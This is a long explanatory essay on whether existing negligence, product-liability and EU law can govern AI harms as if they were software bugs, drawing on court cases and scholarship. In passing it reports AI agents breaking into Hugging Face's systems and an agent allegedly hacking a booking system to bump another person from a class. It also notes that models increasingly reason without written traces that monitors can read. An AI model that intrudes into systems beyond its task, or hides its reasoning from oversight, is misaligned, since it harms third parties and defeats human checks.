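# Treating AI failures like software bugs: what existing negligence and intent-based liability law would and would not cover

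## The argument that a misbehaving AI is a malfunctioning machine

Liability law determines who must pay for a harm and, if the harm is also a crime, whom the state may punish. Courts now have to deal with new harms from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Chatbots publish false accusations, self-driving cars hit pedestrians, and AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by running code or using websites, have broken into computers that nobody told them to access. Each system can involve up to three parties: the developer that trains the model, the deployer that puts it into service, and the user who gives it a task. Lawyers disagree about whether these cases require new legislation.

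Many people think an AI failure is the same kind of problem as an ordinary software defect, and that the liability law for defective software can govern AI too. This claim, the bug analogy, has several versions, which rest on different reasons and sometimes lead to different defendants.

### The legal background

The same event can lead to both a civil case, in which the injured person sues, usually for money, and a criminal case, in which the government prosecutes and can fine or imprison a convicted defendant. Most civil claims over accidents fall under tort law, which covers wrongs other than broken contracts. In the United States, tort law is mainly state law that judges developed case by case.

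The default tort is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. According to *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a primer from the US Congressional Research Service, a plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury the law recognizes. Recognized injuries ordinarily include bodily harm and property damage but often exclude purely financial loss. To prove causation, the plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened but for the breach, and that the two were connected closely enough for liability to be fair. The second requirement, called proximate cause, typically limits liability to harms the defendant could reasonably have anticipated.

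Under strict liability, a person who sells a defective product can owe damages to someone the defect injures, even if nobody was careless in making it. Employers can also be strictly liable for torts that their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employers themselves were not at fault.

Crimes usually require a mental state (mens rea) as well as an act. The Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law* (2026) illustrates the four usual mental states using patrons of a rooftop restaurant whose glasses cause the same injury to someone below. A patron who throws a glass at someone, hoping to hit him, acts purposely. One who drops it on the crowd, practically certain that it will hit someone but without that aim, acts knowingly. One who leaves it on the ledge, aware of a substantial risk that somebody will knock it off, acts recklessly. One who leaves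 it there unaware of a danger that a reasonable person would have seen acts negligently. Some civil wrongs, such as battery and fraud, also depend on what the defendant meant or knew. A small class of crimes, mostly involving things like explosives and toxic substances, requires no mental state.

### The forum debate and the runaway truck

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the incident prompted a post on the discussion forum LessWrong titled *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*. The post's proposal was that whoever deploys an AI should answer for its actions as if the deployer had taken them, in criminal as well as civil law, with the AI's own apparent intent counting as the company's. One commenter replied that this treats a machine as a person. Put as premises and a conclusion, the reply runs:

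1. An AI system is a machine.
2. Machines have no mental states, so a machine cannot be careless or malicious and cannot commit a crime.
3. When a machine causes harm, courts look for a person or company that was careless or meant harm, and hold that party liable. If there is none, the loss stays with the victim.
4. AI systems do not differ from other machines in any way that matters to this inquiry.
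5. So courts should treat harm from AI in the same way, and legislatures need not write a new rule.

One of the commenter's examples is a parked UPS delivery truck that rolls down a hill and kills someone. The other is a car that spins out of control on a highway, injuring its driver and killing a passenger. In the second case, the driver may be guilty of manslaughter for drinking and driving, the manufacturer may have designed the car badly, or a service center may have damaged it. The crash may also have been bad luck, in which case nobody is liable. On this view, it makes no sense to ask who should answer for the car's illegal actions, because a car cannot take any.

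The truck example shows how the elements of negligence work. Duty is easy to establish, since anyone who drives on a public road owes reasonable care to the people nearby. Breach depends on what went wrong. If the driver forgot to set the parking brake, the driver was careless. If the driver set it but UPS had skipped the truck's inspections, the company itself was careless. A death counts as an injury. Factual causation can still defeat a claim based on the driver's forgetting the brake. If a hidden crack meant the brake would not have held anyway, forgetting it made no difference. Proximate cause is easy to show here because a runaway truck hitting a pedestrian is exactly the accident that parking brakes exist to prevent. It would be much harder to show for a neighbor who heard the news that evening and, distracted by it, fell down the stairs.

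If the driver was at fault, UPS pays as well, because the driver was on company business. If the crack was there when the truck left the factory, the family can sue the manufacturer without proving that anyone was careless. But if the driver set the brake, UPS kept up its maintenance and the truck left the factory without defects, the family has no tort claim against any of them. The commenter thinks this result is correct, because liability should give companies a reason to behave responsibly, and holding them liable for events outside their control cannot do that.

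The claim that machines have no mental states was the most disputed in the thread, though much of civil law doesn't depend on it. Negligence is judged by conduct. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) cites an English case of 1837 in which a man had to pay for a fire that started in his hayrick. The test was what a person of ordinary prudence would have done, regardless of the man's own judgment. Strict liability depends even less on anyone's state of mind. Someone who believes that AI systems have intentions can therefore accept the commenter's conclusion for ordinary accidents, and finding that belief absurd doesn't rule out favoring strict liability. The claim matters far more for wrongs that require intent, because a court may find none if no human intended the harm and the machine cannot intend anything.

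The description of what courts do with machines is also too narrow. A machine that leaves the factory with a flaw is the textbook case for strict liability. Another participant in the forum thread therefore made too general a claim, and a wrong one, in writing that the law does not apply strict liability to machines that malfunction. A further commenter pointed out that the law has special rules for dangerous machines, such as compulsory car insurance. Classing an AI as a machine therefore does not by itself limit liability to people who were careless, because some of the law on machines requires no fault.

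The commenter asserted more than argued that AI is no different from a truck in any way that matters. A participant objected that nobody asks a tractor to plant seeds and then finds that it has broken into the neighbor's tool shed to steal some. A short, innocent instruction to an AI agent can lead to conduct far outside the task. This is a fair objection to the comparison, but it does not clearly defeat the conclusion. Someone else in the thread used heavy machinery to argue that OpenAI had been negligent. They imagined an operator who starts several hundred earthmoving vehicles behind a chicken-wire fence, walks away, and returns to find that one has slipped into gear and torn up a warehouse across the road. They argued that leaving AI agents unsupervised would if anything be worse, because AI agents, unlike earthmovers, have a record of planning such things. On this view, a company that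 knows its agents are unpredictable has reason to take more care, and it looks careless under existing negligence law if it does not.

Another complaint was that the manufacturer, the delivery company and the customer are separate in the truck case, but an AI company may be both manufacturer and delivery company. Its terms of service also shift the risk to the customer. The commenter doubted that such terms would hold up in court, and thought that whether OpenAI or its customer is liable should depend on the facts of each case.

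### Versions with other foundations

Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, reaches a similar conclusion from how laws are made, without relying on what kind of thing an AI is. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that tort, contract and fraud law are general rules that apply whatever tool is involved, and that legislatures tend to write bad special rules for new technologies. They know too little about where the technology is going, listen to the largest incumbents, and seldom fix the laws later. Early elevator laws are an example. New York barred women from operating elevators before seven in the morning, and Minnesota required licensed attendants, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people.

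Defamation by chatbot is Dickinson's strongest example of a harm that existing law can handle. The tort has never required a human author, only that the defendant published a false and damaging statement with the necessary fault. Dickinson cites a 1983 Georgia case, in which a phone book had printed an auto repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear," as "Get it in rear," as an example of libel liability for a printing error. A company fits the same pattern if its badly designed model invents a criminal record, or if it keeps publishing the invention after learning of it.

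Dickinson acknowledges that some cases are less clear. A self-driving car might swerve to avoid an obstacle that does not exist, and investigators may be unable to tell whether a coding choice, poor training data or an odd interaction between subsystems was responsible. Dickinson offers three options for such cases. Courts could change nothing, so that a victim who cannot prove a wrong recovers nothing and has to rely on private insurance. They could presume carelessness from the accident itself, under a doctrine called res ipsa loquitur ("the thing speaks for itself"), and require the defendant to show that it took adequate care. Or they could impose true strict liability for physical injuries that AI systems cause.

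On this account, existing law includes both doing nothing and imposing strict liability, which are close to opposite answers for the person in the other car. Dickinson acknowledges that US courts have drifted back toward a negligence standard for badly designed products, so a judge who held an AI developer strictly liable for a design flaw would be changing the law, not just applying it. Dickinson's position and the forum post's could therefore lead to much the same rule on civil liability, but they would differ on whether judges or legislators should adopt it.

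The Belgian legal scholar Maarten Herbosch stays closer to the machine comparison. In *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (2025), he argues that current AI agents resemble traditional products more than most commentators assume, and that negligence and product liability will suffice with targeted adjustments. He grants that victims will struggle to prove carelessness and causation, and that faster progress in AI may require more fundamental reform. His longer article, *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), starts from the point that AI, unlike traditional software, produces outcomes its developers and deployers cannot fully anticipate. He holds that present law can handle this difference for now. He took this position in December 2025, seven months before the Hugging Face break-in.

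Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders also want to apply existing principles, but they compare AI to a person rather than a machine. In *AI and Liability* (2026), they argue that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. A company that hired human writers would be liable for errors in their summaries, and it would be bound by contracts that its human representative signed in its name. A doctor who gave dangerously wrong advice would be liable for malpractice. Firms that replace these people with software should not escape liability.

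Treating an AI as an employee would create more liability than treating it as a truck, because a careful employer still pays for an employee's carelessness, while a careful owner may owe nothing when a truck rolls away. But employers answer only for torts, so a court would first have to decide whether the AI's conduct would have been a tort had a human done it. It could ask whether a competent doctor would have given the advice, without any theory about what goes on inside the model. It would still be judging the machine's conduct, which the forum commenter thought incoherent. Agency law also requires two persons. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026) opens with the standard definition, in which a principal and an agent, both persons, agree that one will act under the other's control. An AI is not a legal person, so Schneier and Sanders are careful to say how the law *should* treat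 it.

Schneier and Sanders's leading examples support a more modest claim. In 2024 Air Canada lost a case in which it argued that its chatbot, which had promised a customer a discount, was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. They read the decision as a possible precedent for a duty of care over chatbots, but a duty of care is a negligence concept that suits a machine just as well. They also cite a German ruling of June 2026 that held Google liable for its AI search summaries. They calculate that Google could be producing 16,000 faulty summaries a second at an error rate of about 10 percent. That figure assumes a summary for every search. They are content for some products to disappear if liability on that scale makes them unprofitable.

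### Whether existing law applies, and whether it is enough

Much of this debate mixes two claims. The first is that existing law applies to AI, so a company cannot defeat a lawsuit just by pointing out that a model caused the harm. Hardly anyone disputes this. Even the person who proposed no-fault liability wrote in the forum thread that the aim was to work out how existing law applies to AI without rewriting the legal code. The second claim, that existing law is enough, is disputed.

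Existing law can resolve a claim over AI harm and still leave the victim uncompensated. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which publishes non-binding statements of English law, issued one on AI harms that nobody caused deliberately. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), a law firm's summary, the taskforce concluded that English law can generally deal with such harms without a new AI-specific regime. AI systems have no legal personality, so responsibility has to fall on the people and companies around them, and which of them is liable will usually depend on the familiar tests of duty, breach, causation and foreseeability. But the taskforce expects strict product liability to cover AI only in fairly narrow circumstances, mainly where the AI is part of a physical product. Elsewhere, if nobody was at fault, "the risk of harm lies where it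 falls", which means the victim bears the loss.

Whether that is good enough depends on the purpose of liability, which the Congressional Research Service lists as compensation, deterrence and punishment. Dickinson argues that insurance compensates accident victims more efficiently than lawsuits do, so victims without a legal claim can still be compensated. This is more convincing for car crashes, where people already carry insurance, than for false accusations or wrecked businesses.

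The two sides disagree more sharply about deterrence. The UPS commenter sees no use in charging companies for what they could not have prevented. The no-fault post argues that full responsibility pushes companies to reduce harm, whereas a fault rule rewards paperwork that makes them look blameless. Another participant added that a developer who fears a negligence suit may prefer not to study its model's dangers, because the findings could later be used as evidence against it. Courts can weaken that incentive by treating a failure to test as careless in itself, but they would need some idea of how much testing a reasonable developer does. The participant said good standards for this do not yet exist.

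## How the law treats ordinary software defects

If courts treat a misbehaving AI as buggy software, AI companies will take on the liability that software companies have now, which is surprisingly limited in the United States. A company that sells a defective ladder can expect to pay the people who fall off it, but one that sells a defective accounting program has often owed its customers a refund at most. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, calls this software's "liability wall". A federal statute, Section 230, shields websites from liability for what their users post, but no law exempts software in general. The protection comes from contracts and from how judges have applied ordinary tort rules, and it is far stronger against some claims than others.

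### What has protected software makers

Most software comes with a licence that usually disclaims warranties, excludes liability for lost profits and other knock-on losses, and caps any remaining liability. Makers of physical goods once used similar disclaimers against people injured by their products, until courts stopped enforcing them in the mid-20th century. Courts still mostly enforce software licence terms, even though customers can rarely negotiate them.

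Customers who sue in tort to avoid the licence face the economic loss rule, which usually bars negligence claims for purely financial loss. If a faulty update makes a factory robot crush a worker's hand, the worker has a tort claim. If the update only stops the robot for a week, the factory's owner generally has to rely on the contract to recover the lost profits. The US Supreme Court gave the standard reason for the rule in *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), a maritime case about supertanker turbines that had damaged only themselves. A buyer who worries that a product will not work can bargain for a warranty or a lower price, and allowing a tort claim would interfere with that bargain.

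The rule also affects people who had no chance to bargain. When a software failure closes a port, the port, the truckers, the shops awaiting deliveries and the shops' customers all lose money, and judges have been unwilling to let all of them sue. The rule has exceptions for fraud and for some duties independent of the contract, though these vary by state. Herbosch notes that product liability consistently limits recovery for purely economic loss, while negligence law does so only sometimes.

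Courts have also not held programmers to the standard that applies to doctors and architects, who are judged by what a competent member of their profession would have done. In *Chatlos Systems v. National Cash Register* (1979), a federal court in New Jersey refused to recognize a tort of "computer malpractice", reasoning that technical complexity alone did not justify greater liability. Programmers still owe ordinary reasonable care, but they have no licensing board or settled body of professional practice for a plaintiff to measure them against. Hyperdimensional gives this absence as a reason lawyers have struggled to bring negligence claims over software.

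Strict liability for defective goods covers only products, which courts traditionally understood as tangible things for sale. Software that mainly provides information can look more like a professional's advice. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on a mushroom encyclopedia, picked and ate poisonous mushrooms, and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, though it suggested in passing that software that fails to do its job might be one. Herbosch expects courts to class AI agents as products. He thinks the argument for calling an AI a service is strongest when its developer runs it and charges for the output, which is how most people use chatbots.

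### A bad bid, a runaway car and a failed update

The licence barrier was most effective in the Supreme Court of Washington's *MA Mortenson Co. v. Timberline Software Corporation* (2000). Mortenson, a national construction contractor, ordered Timberline's bidding software in July 1993 and used it that December to bid for work on a Seattle medical center. The program showed the same error message 19 times on the day Mortenson prepared the bid, but Mortenson submitted it anyway. It won the job, then found that its bid was about $1.95 million too low.

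Mortenson had better evidence than most victims of a software bug. In an internal memo written seven weeks before the order, Timberline described a bug that appeared under four unusual conditions and concluded that it did not seem to be a major problem. Timberline had sent a newer version of the software to some of the other customers who had encountered the bug. Its lead programmer acknowledged that following the steps in the memo could reproduce Mortenson's error message.

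None of this helped Mortenson, because the license, which Timberline had printed on the disk pouches and in the manuals, capped damages at the license fee. Mortenson said it had never seen those terms. The court assumed this was true but held that Mortenson had accepted the terms by using the software. It also held that the cap was not unfair enough to strike down, since Mortenson was an experienced commercial buyer and the terms were not hidden. A dissenting judge thought the parties had already made their contract when Timberline's dealer signed the purchase order, so the license was only a proposal to change it.

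The majority also adopted the reasoning of an earlier case about faulty boat engines, in which a court had found it especially important to enforce agreed limits on damages when goods are experimental and their performance is hard to predict. An AI developer could make almost the same argument. Between two businesses with a contract, the unpredictability of AI may be a reason to enforce the agreed limit, even though people often cite it as a reason for more liability.

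*Bookout v. Toyota* (2013) concerned car software and a fatal crash. In September 2007, Jean Bookout was leaving an Oklahoma highway in a 2005 Camry when the car sped up and she could not stop it. She pulled the parking brake, leaving a long skid mark, but the car hit an embankment. Bookout was badly injured and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. Toyota blamed driver error. NASA engineers, working on a federal investigation of similar complaints, had found no electronic fault that would explain them.

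The plaintiffs' main expert, the software engineer Michael Barr, examined the source code that controlled the throttle and testified that it was badly built. He said that if one of its tasks stopped running, the throttle could stay open without the car's safeguards catching it. He could not show which bug had affected Bookout's car, because a failure of this kind would leave no trace, but he thought a software failure was the more likely explanation. The jury awarded $1.5 million to Bookout and $1.5 million to Schwarz's family. It also found that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard, which allowed the jury to consider punitive damages, but Toyota settled for an undisclosed sum before the jury could do so.

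Mortenson lost and Bookout won, although Mortenson had much stronger evidence of a particular bug. The Bookout verdict, which was followed by a settlement, does not bind other courts, and another jury might have believed Toyota. Even so, the case is good evidence for the bug analogy, because it shows that a lay jury can decide a dispute about opaque software with competing experts and no identified line of faulty code. But Bookout's lawyers had advantages that someone harmed by a chatbot may lack, since a car is clearly a product and no license capped Toyota's liability for a death.

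The dispute between Delta Air Lines and the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike will test how much a customer can recover for purely financial losses. On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its Falcon security software, which crashed Windows computers around the world. The outage cost the largest US companies an estimated $5.4 billion, according to Gizmodo. Delta canceled about 7,000 flights. It says it lost $550 million in revenue and extra costs but saved $50 million on fuel. A lawyer for CrowdStrike put the company's liability at less than $10 million, or under 2 percent of Delta's claimed net loss, according to the Associated Press' *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024).

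Delta sued in Georgia that October, alleging that CrowdStrike skipped even minimal testing and sent the update to everyone at once instead of in stages (CRN, *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*). CrowdStrike says Delta recovered slowly because its systems were outdated and it refused help. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reports that Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let much of the case go ahead in May 2025, including a claim for gross negligence. The judge noted Delta's allegation that testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the error.

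Proving gross negligence would help Delta far more than proving ordinary negligence, because in Georgia a contractual liability cap generally doesn't protect a company that failed to take even slight care. Delta is also suing for computer trespass, which avoids the economic loss rule in a different way, because the duty to stay out of other people's computers comes from a statute and not from the contract. AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage* reports that this claim survived too, but some of the fraud allegations did not. According to ch-aviation, CrowdStrike replies that its subscription agreement authorized it to access and update Delta's systems.

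These rulings were based on Delta's allegations, before Delta had to prove them. In its report for the quarter ending April 30, 2026, CrowdStrike told investors that the parties were still exchanging evidence. It described its settlement offers to other customers as immaterial in amount and fully covered by insurance.

Delta's passengers fared worse, even though no liability cap applied to them because they had never accepted a CrowdStrike license. They sued for negligence and public nuisance over their delayed and canceled flights. A federal court in Texas dismissed the case in June 2025, and an appeals court affirmed the dismissal on May 20, 2026. According to CrowdStrike's announcement of the trial court's ruling, the federal Airline Deregulation Act blocks state-law claims related to airline services, even against a company that isn't an airline. Without that statute, the passengers would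 probably have had to overcome the economic loss rule.

### Who recovers for a software failure

A victim's chance of recovering damages therefore depends heavily on whether the loss was an injury or only money, and on whether the victim had agreed to the maker's terms. The type of loss matters more. The Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted for sales of goods, presumes that a limit on damages for personal injury from consumer goods is unconscionable, but it does not presume this for commercial losses. This gives an injured customer a good chance of overcoming a cap like the one that defeated Mortenson's claim.

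Someone who never agreed to a software license isn't bound by it, but still needs a valid legal claim to recover anything. Barbara Schwarz had bought nothing from Toyota, and her family recovered as much as the driver did. But a person who has lost only money may get nothing, even when no license applies. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian who asked an AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class. That person had not agreed to the AI company's terms, but had no injury or damaged property to sue over in negligence.

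Hyperdimensional argues that contracts are often the best way for businesses to share foreseeable risks, and that traditional software should keep its protection. This is partly right, since Mortenson could have checked a bid that had produced 19 error messages, and software would cost more if every seller had to insure every customer's construction project. But the argument works only between parties who deal with each other. One of the essay's readers objected that the harder cases involve a negligent developer and an injured third party with no contract between them. Such cases will become more common as AI agents do more on other people's websites and computers.

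Treating AI exactly like ordinary software would leave victims to bear many purely financial losses, including some that developers carelessly caused. Anyone who wants AI companies to pay for these losses needs to argue either that they should get less protection from liability than software companies have had, or that software companies have had too much.

### Three kinds of product defect

Injured people can also sue under product liability law. A plaintiff has to show that the thing was a product, that it was defective when it left the seller's control, and that the defect caused the injury. American law recognizes three kinds of defect, which John Villasenor's Brookings policy brief *Products liability law as a way to address AI harms* illustrates with an AI system that helps doctors find abnormalities in MRI scans.

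A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design. Villasenor imagines a maker of software that reads medical scans who promises that it will learn from radiologists' corrections but, by an oversight, leaves that feature out. A design defect is a flaw in the design itself, so every copy has it. The software might get better at spotting some abnormalities over time but much worse at others, because its maker didn't design it to avoid that tradeoff. A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a risk they could have avoided. If the software is unreliable on low-resolution images and the maker doesn't mention this, a doctor may trust a reading they shouldn't.

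The distinction matters because only manufacturing defects bring truly strict liability. A soda company pays for the one bottle in a million that explodes, however careful its inspections were. For design defects, many courts follow the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's influential 1998 summary of the law. It uses a risk-utility test, under which a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product unreasonably dangerous. Hyperdimensional had to correct an earlier essay that described liability for design defects as strict, and Herbosch complains that some scholars still rely on the older rule.

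Suppose, with invented numbers, that a scan reader misses 40 tumors a year that a retrained version would catch. Each miss does about $500,000 of harm, and the retraining costs $5 million a year. The maker could have prevented $20 million of harm for $5 million, so its design is probably defective. Suppose that another $5 million would catch four more tumors. That would prevent only $2 million of harm, so the maker doesn't have to spend the money, and those four patients have no design claim. A judge deciding whether the maker had been negligent would do much the same calculation.

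Most harmful AI outputs fall under this test. When a chatbot gives dangerous advice, the model is usually running as its developer built it, unlike a cracked bottle, which departs from its intended design. Every user has access to the same model, and the developer knew it would sometimes be wrong. The complaint is that the developer should have designed it differently.

The victim then has to propose a better design. Herbosch suggests that it might use other training data, add human oversight, or even do without AI, though a product that lacks the AI's advantages may not count as a reasonable alternative. After a self-driving car crash, the victim might have to show that the developer should have anticipated and tested for that kind of scenario, which can be very hard because there are countless possible scenarios. A warning claim may be easier to explain to a jury, but a developer can often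 satisfy its duty to warn by warning the doctor who uses the tool, even if the patient never sees the warning.

Still, the design test differs somewhat from negligence. The jury judges the product rather than the people who made it, so a victim need not find out who at the company was careless. Some states also use a consumer expectations test, under which a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Herbosch considers this somewhat stricter, though a developer can lower expectations by disclosing its product's failings. California allows either test. If a plaintiff there shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. This could make a real difference to the lawsuits against OpenAI, many of which are in California.

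University of Washington law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to show that a company was careless in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Ryan Clarkson, whose firm sues AI companies, is more optimistic and thinks existing consumer-protection and product law can handle many of these cases. Clarkson has an obvious interest in being right, but a plaintiff can win without strict liability, as *Bookout* shows.

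### The chatbot suits

Courts have moved some way toward treating software features as products. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents blamed a fatal high-speed crash on a Snapchat filter that displayed how fast the user was going. The appeals court held that Section 230 did not block their negligent design claim, but it did not decide whether Snap was liable. Hyperdimensional therefore overstates the ruling when it says Snap "has been found to have tort liability".

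*Garcia v. Character Technologies* raised the same issue for a chatbot. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with AI characters on the app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. Her claims included defective design, failure to warn and negligence. The defendants replied that the app was a service and that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output.

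In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to proceed. She treated Character.AI as a product for claims about defects in the app, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The court in the mushroom case drew a similar line between a product and the contents of a book, but that line is harder to draw for a chatbot. An age check is clearly part of the app, while a persona's tendency to encourage a distressed child is both a design feature and a pattern in the chatbot's words. Judge Conway also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

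Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so the case never reached a jury. The ruling is one trial judge's view of the allegations in a complaint. Other courts can find it persuasive, but no appeals court reviewed it, and Garcia never had to prove that the design caused Sewell's death.

Similar claims against OpenAI are still pending. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued the company in San Francisco. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in them. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use. Seven more suits followed in California that November, four over suicides and three over psychological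 harm to users who survived. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son had killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had fed his delusions about her. Because her son was the one using ChatGPT, Adams was not a party to its terms.

According to Axios, OpenAI faced a dozen suits by August 2026 alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to deaths, mental distress or a public nuisance. These suits are a fair test of the bug analogy because the families are using existing law, and their losses are of the kind the law treats as most serious. They still have to show that a safer design was available and that it would probably have changed the outcome for a person already in distress.

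### Treating bad training data like a bad part

Herbosch thinks existing law can handle AI with adjustments, but that it does not create the right incentives today. On his economic analysis, developers should ideally be strictly liable for the harm their AI agents cause, because they are usually best placed to prevent it. He makes exceptions where a well-informed deployer chose to take the risk, or where the AI has large benefits for society that its developer can't charge for. In the second case, he would spread some of the cost through insurance or public subsidy. Present law falls short because the design test is based on reasonableness and product liability does not cover economic loss.

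Herbosch's main adjustment is to treat training data that makes an agent perform badly as a manufacturing defect. He argues that the developer should then be liable even if it took every reasonable precaution. This classification depends on what counts as the product. If the product includes the whole training process, the choice of data is part of the design. If the product is only the finished model, meaning the numerical parameters that turn an input into an output, then training is the manufacturing process and the data is a raw material.

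A developer might train software to read medical scans on 100,000 purchased images, 3,000 of which have tumors labeled as healthy tissue. The developer meant to use correct labels, so the mislabeled data looks very much like a bad batch of steel. Under strict liability, an injured patient would not have to argue about how many labels a reasonable developer checks.

The proposal is less convincing when a developer deliberately trains a chatbot on a large part of the internet. Much of that text is false or cruel, but it is the material the developer intended to use. Calling the data defective requires a standard for how good it should have been, and a court setting that standard would again have to ask what was reasonable. Herbosch acknowledges that no established case law supports his classification and that bad data is only one source of bad output. At one point he extends the idea to inadequate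 training in general, which would cover many more failures but leave little distinction between manufacturing and design defects.

As a more modest alternative, he suggests that courts apply the existing design test strictly. Where a human could do the job, a court should seriously consider whether not using AI at all would have been the safer design.

### The European Union's new product rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. Products already on the market by then stay under the old rules. The new directive expressly covers software, including AI systems, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. The main exception is free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Hyperdimensional mistakenly wrote that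 Europe's software liability rules do not cover AI. The EU did withdraw a proposal on AI liability, but that proposal was separate from the directive.

The directive removes several of the barriers that protect American software makers. Companies cannot use a contract to exclude or limit their liability to an injured person. Victims have to show that the product lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, but not that anyone was careless. When courts judge a product's safety, they must consider its ability to keep learning after release. A maker also remains responsible for defects that arise later from updates under its control, or from its failure to supply updates needed to keep the product safe.

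The directive still bars purely financial claims. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damaged property or lost data. Injury includes medically recognized psychological harm, which matters for chatbots. The directive excludes property that people use exclusively for work and data they use for professional purposes. Mortenson and Delta would therefore get nothing under it and would have to rely on their contracts or on national law.

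Victims still have to prove the defect, their loss and the causal link, but the directive makes this easier. For example, if an AI scan reader missed a patient's tumor and she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the developer fails to disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if she shows that the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or that it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

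She might instead receive 10,000 pages that no one outside the company can interpret. If technical complexity still makes her case excessively difficult to prove, she only has to show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely, and the court must then presume it. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. It can also request disclosure of the patient's records if it needs them to defend itself.

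Developers can also defend themselves by showing that the defect resulted from complying with a legal requirement, or that it probably did not exist when they released the product, unless it came from software or updates they controlled. They can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states may restrict this defense. It depends on the general state of knowledge, not on what the company knew, and it may not excuse a known type of failure that was undetectable in a particular case. In 1995 Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused the equivalent defense under the old directive to a company whose mineral water bottle had exploded, because the industry knew that bottles could have hairline cracks, even if no inspection could have found this one. A developer that knows its models sometimes invent facts would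 be in a similar position. It would have a better argument if its model did something that no researcher had thought possible.

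## How AI failures differ from software bugs

The bug in Timberline's bidding software was typical. It came from code a programmer wrote, and following known steps could reproduce it. A programmer who finds a bug like this rewrites the faulty lines and usually adds a regression test, a short program that repeats the steps and reports an error if the bug returns.

Developers write the training code and choose the data for a large AI model, but the training process sets the model's billions of numerical parameters, or weights. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, considers generative AI opaque in a way that ordinary software is not. Nobody programs a chatbot's individual replies the way a programmer scripts a video game character's lines.

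Faults in an AI model are harder to locate, reproduce, and fix than software bugs. It is also harder to agree on what counts as a fault and to limit the harm it can do. Each of these difficulties affects a different part of a lawsuit.

### Locating the fault

In a case about ordinary software, an expert can read the source code and judge whether it was badly built, as Michael Barr did in *Bookout*. An expert who opened a file of model weights would see only a very long list of numbers. The problem usually starts in the training data, which is far too large to check. FineWeb, a popular public dataset, contains about 11 trillion words, which would take someone reading 250 words a minute without stopping about 85,000 years to read. Bad behavior also tends to come from the combined effect of many documents, so there may be no single document that caused it.

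Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model, and two leading teams have become less ambitious. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering for more practical problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar change at Anthropic, whose team once aimed to understand models' mechanisms fully and now favors work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason for Anthropic's change is a growing need to find the root causes of misbehavior by Claude and other systems. Developers therefore do investigate individual failures, and a plaintiff could ask for the results.

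Nick Cammarata is more hopeful in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. His working hypothesis is that researchers can now understand most neurons, a network's basic computing units, even in models with trillions of parameters. If he is right, investigations will get easier, but investigators who know what individual neurons do will still be far from knowing why a model gave a particular customer a particular answer.

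Investigators often rely instead on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. This evidence may be becoming less informative. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has reported a decline in how well people can monitor GPT-6 Astra's reasoning.

The lack of a faulty line of code mainly makes breach harder to prove, because a plaintiff claiming negligence has to identify careless conduct. The plaintiff can still criticize a decision, such as using unsuitable data, skipping a test or releasing the model too early. Choosing a defendant is also harder, because if nobody can tell whether the training, the deployer's instructions or the user's request caused the failure, each party can blame the others.

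### Reproducing it

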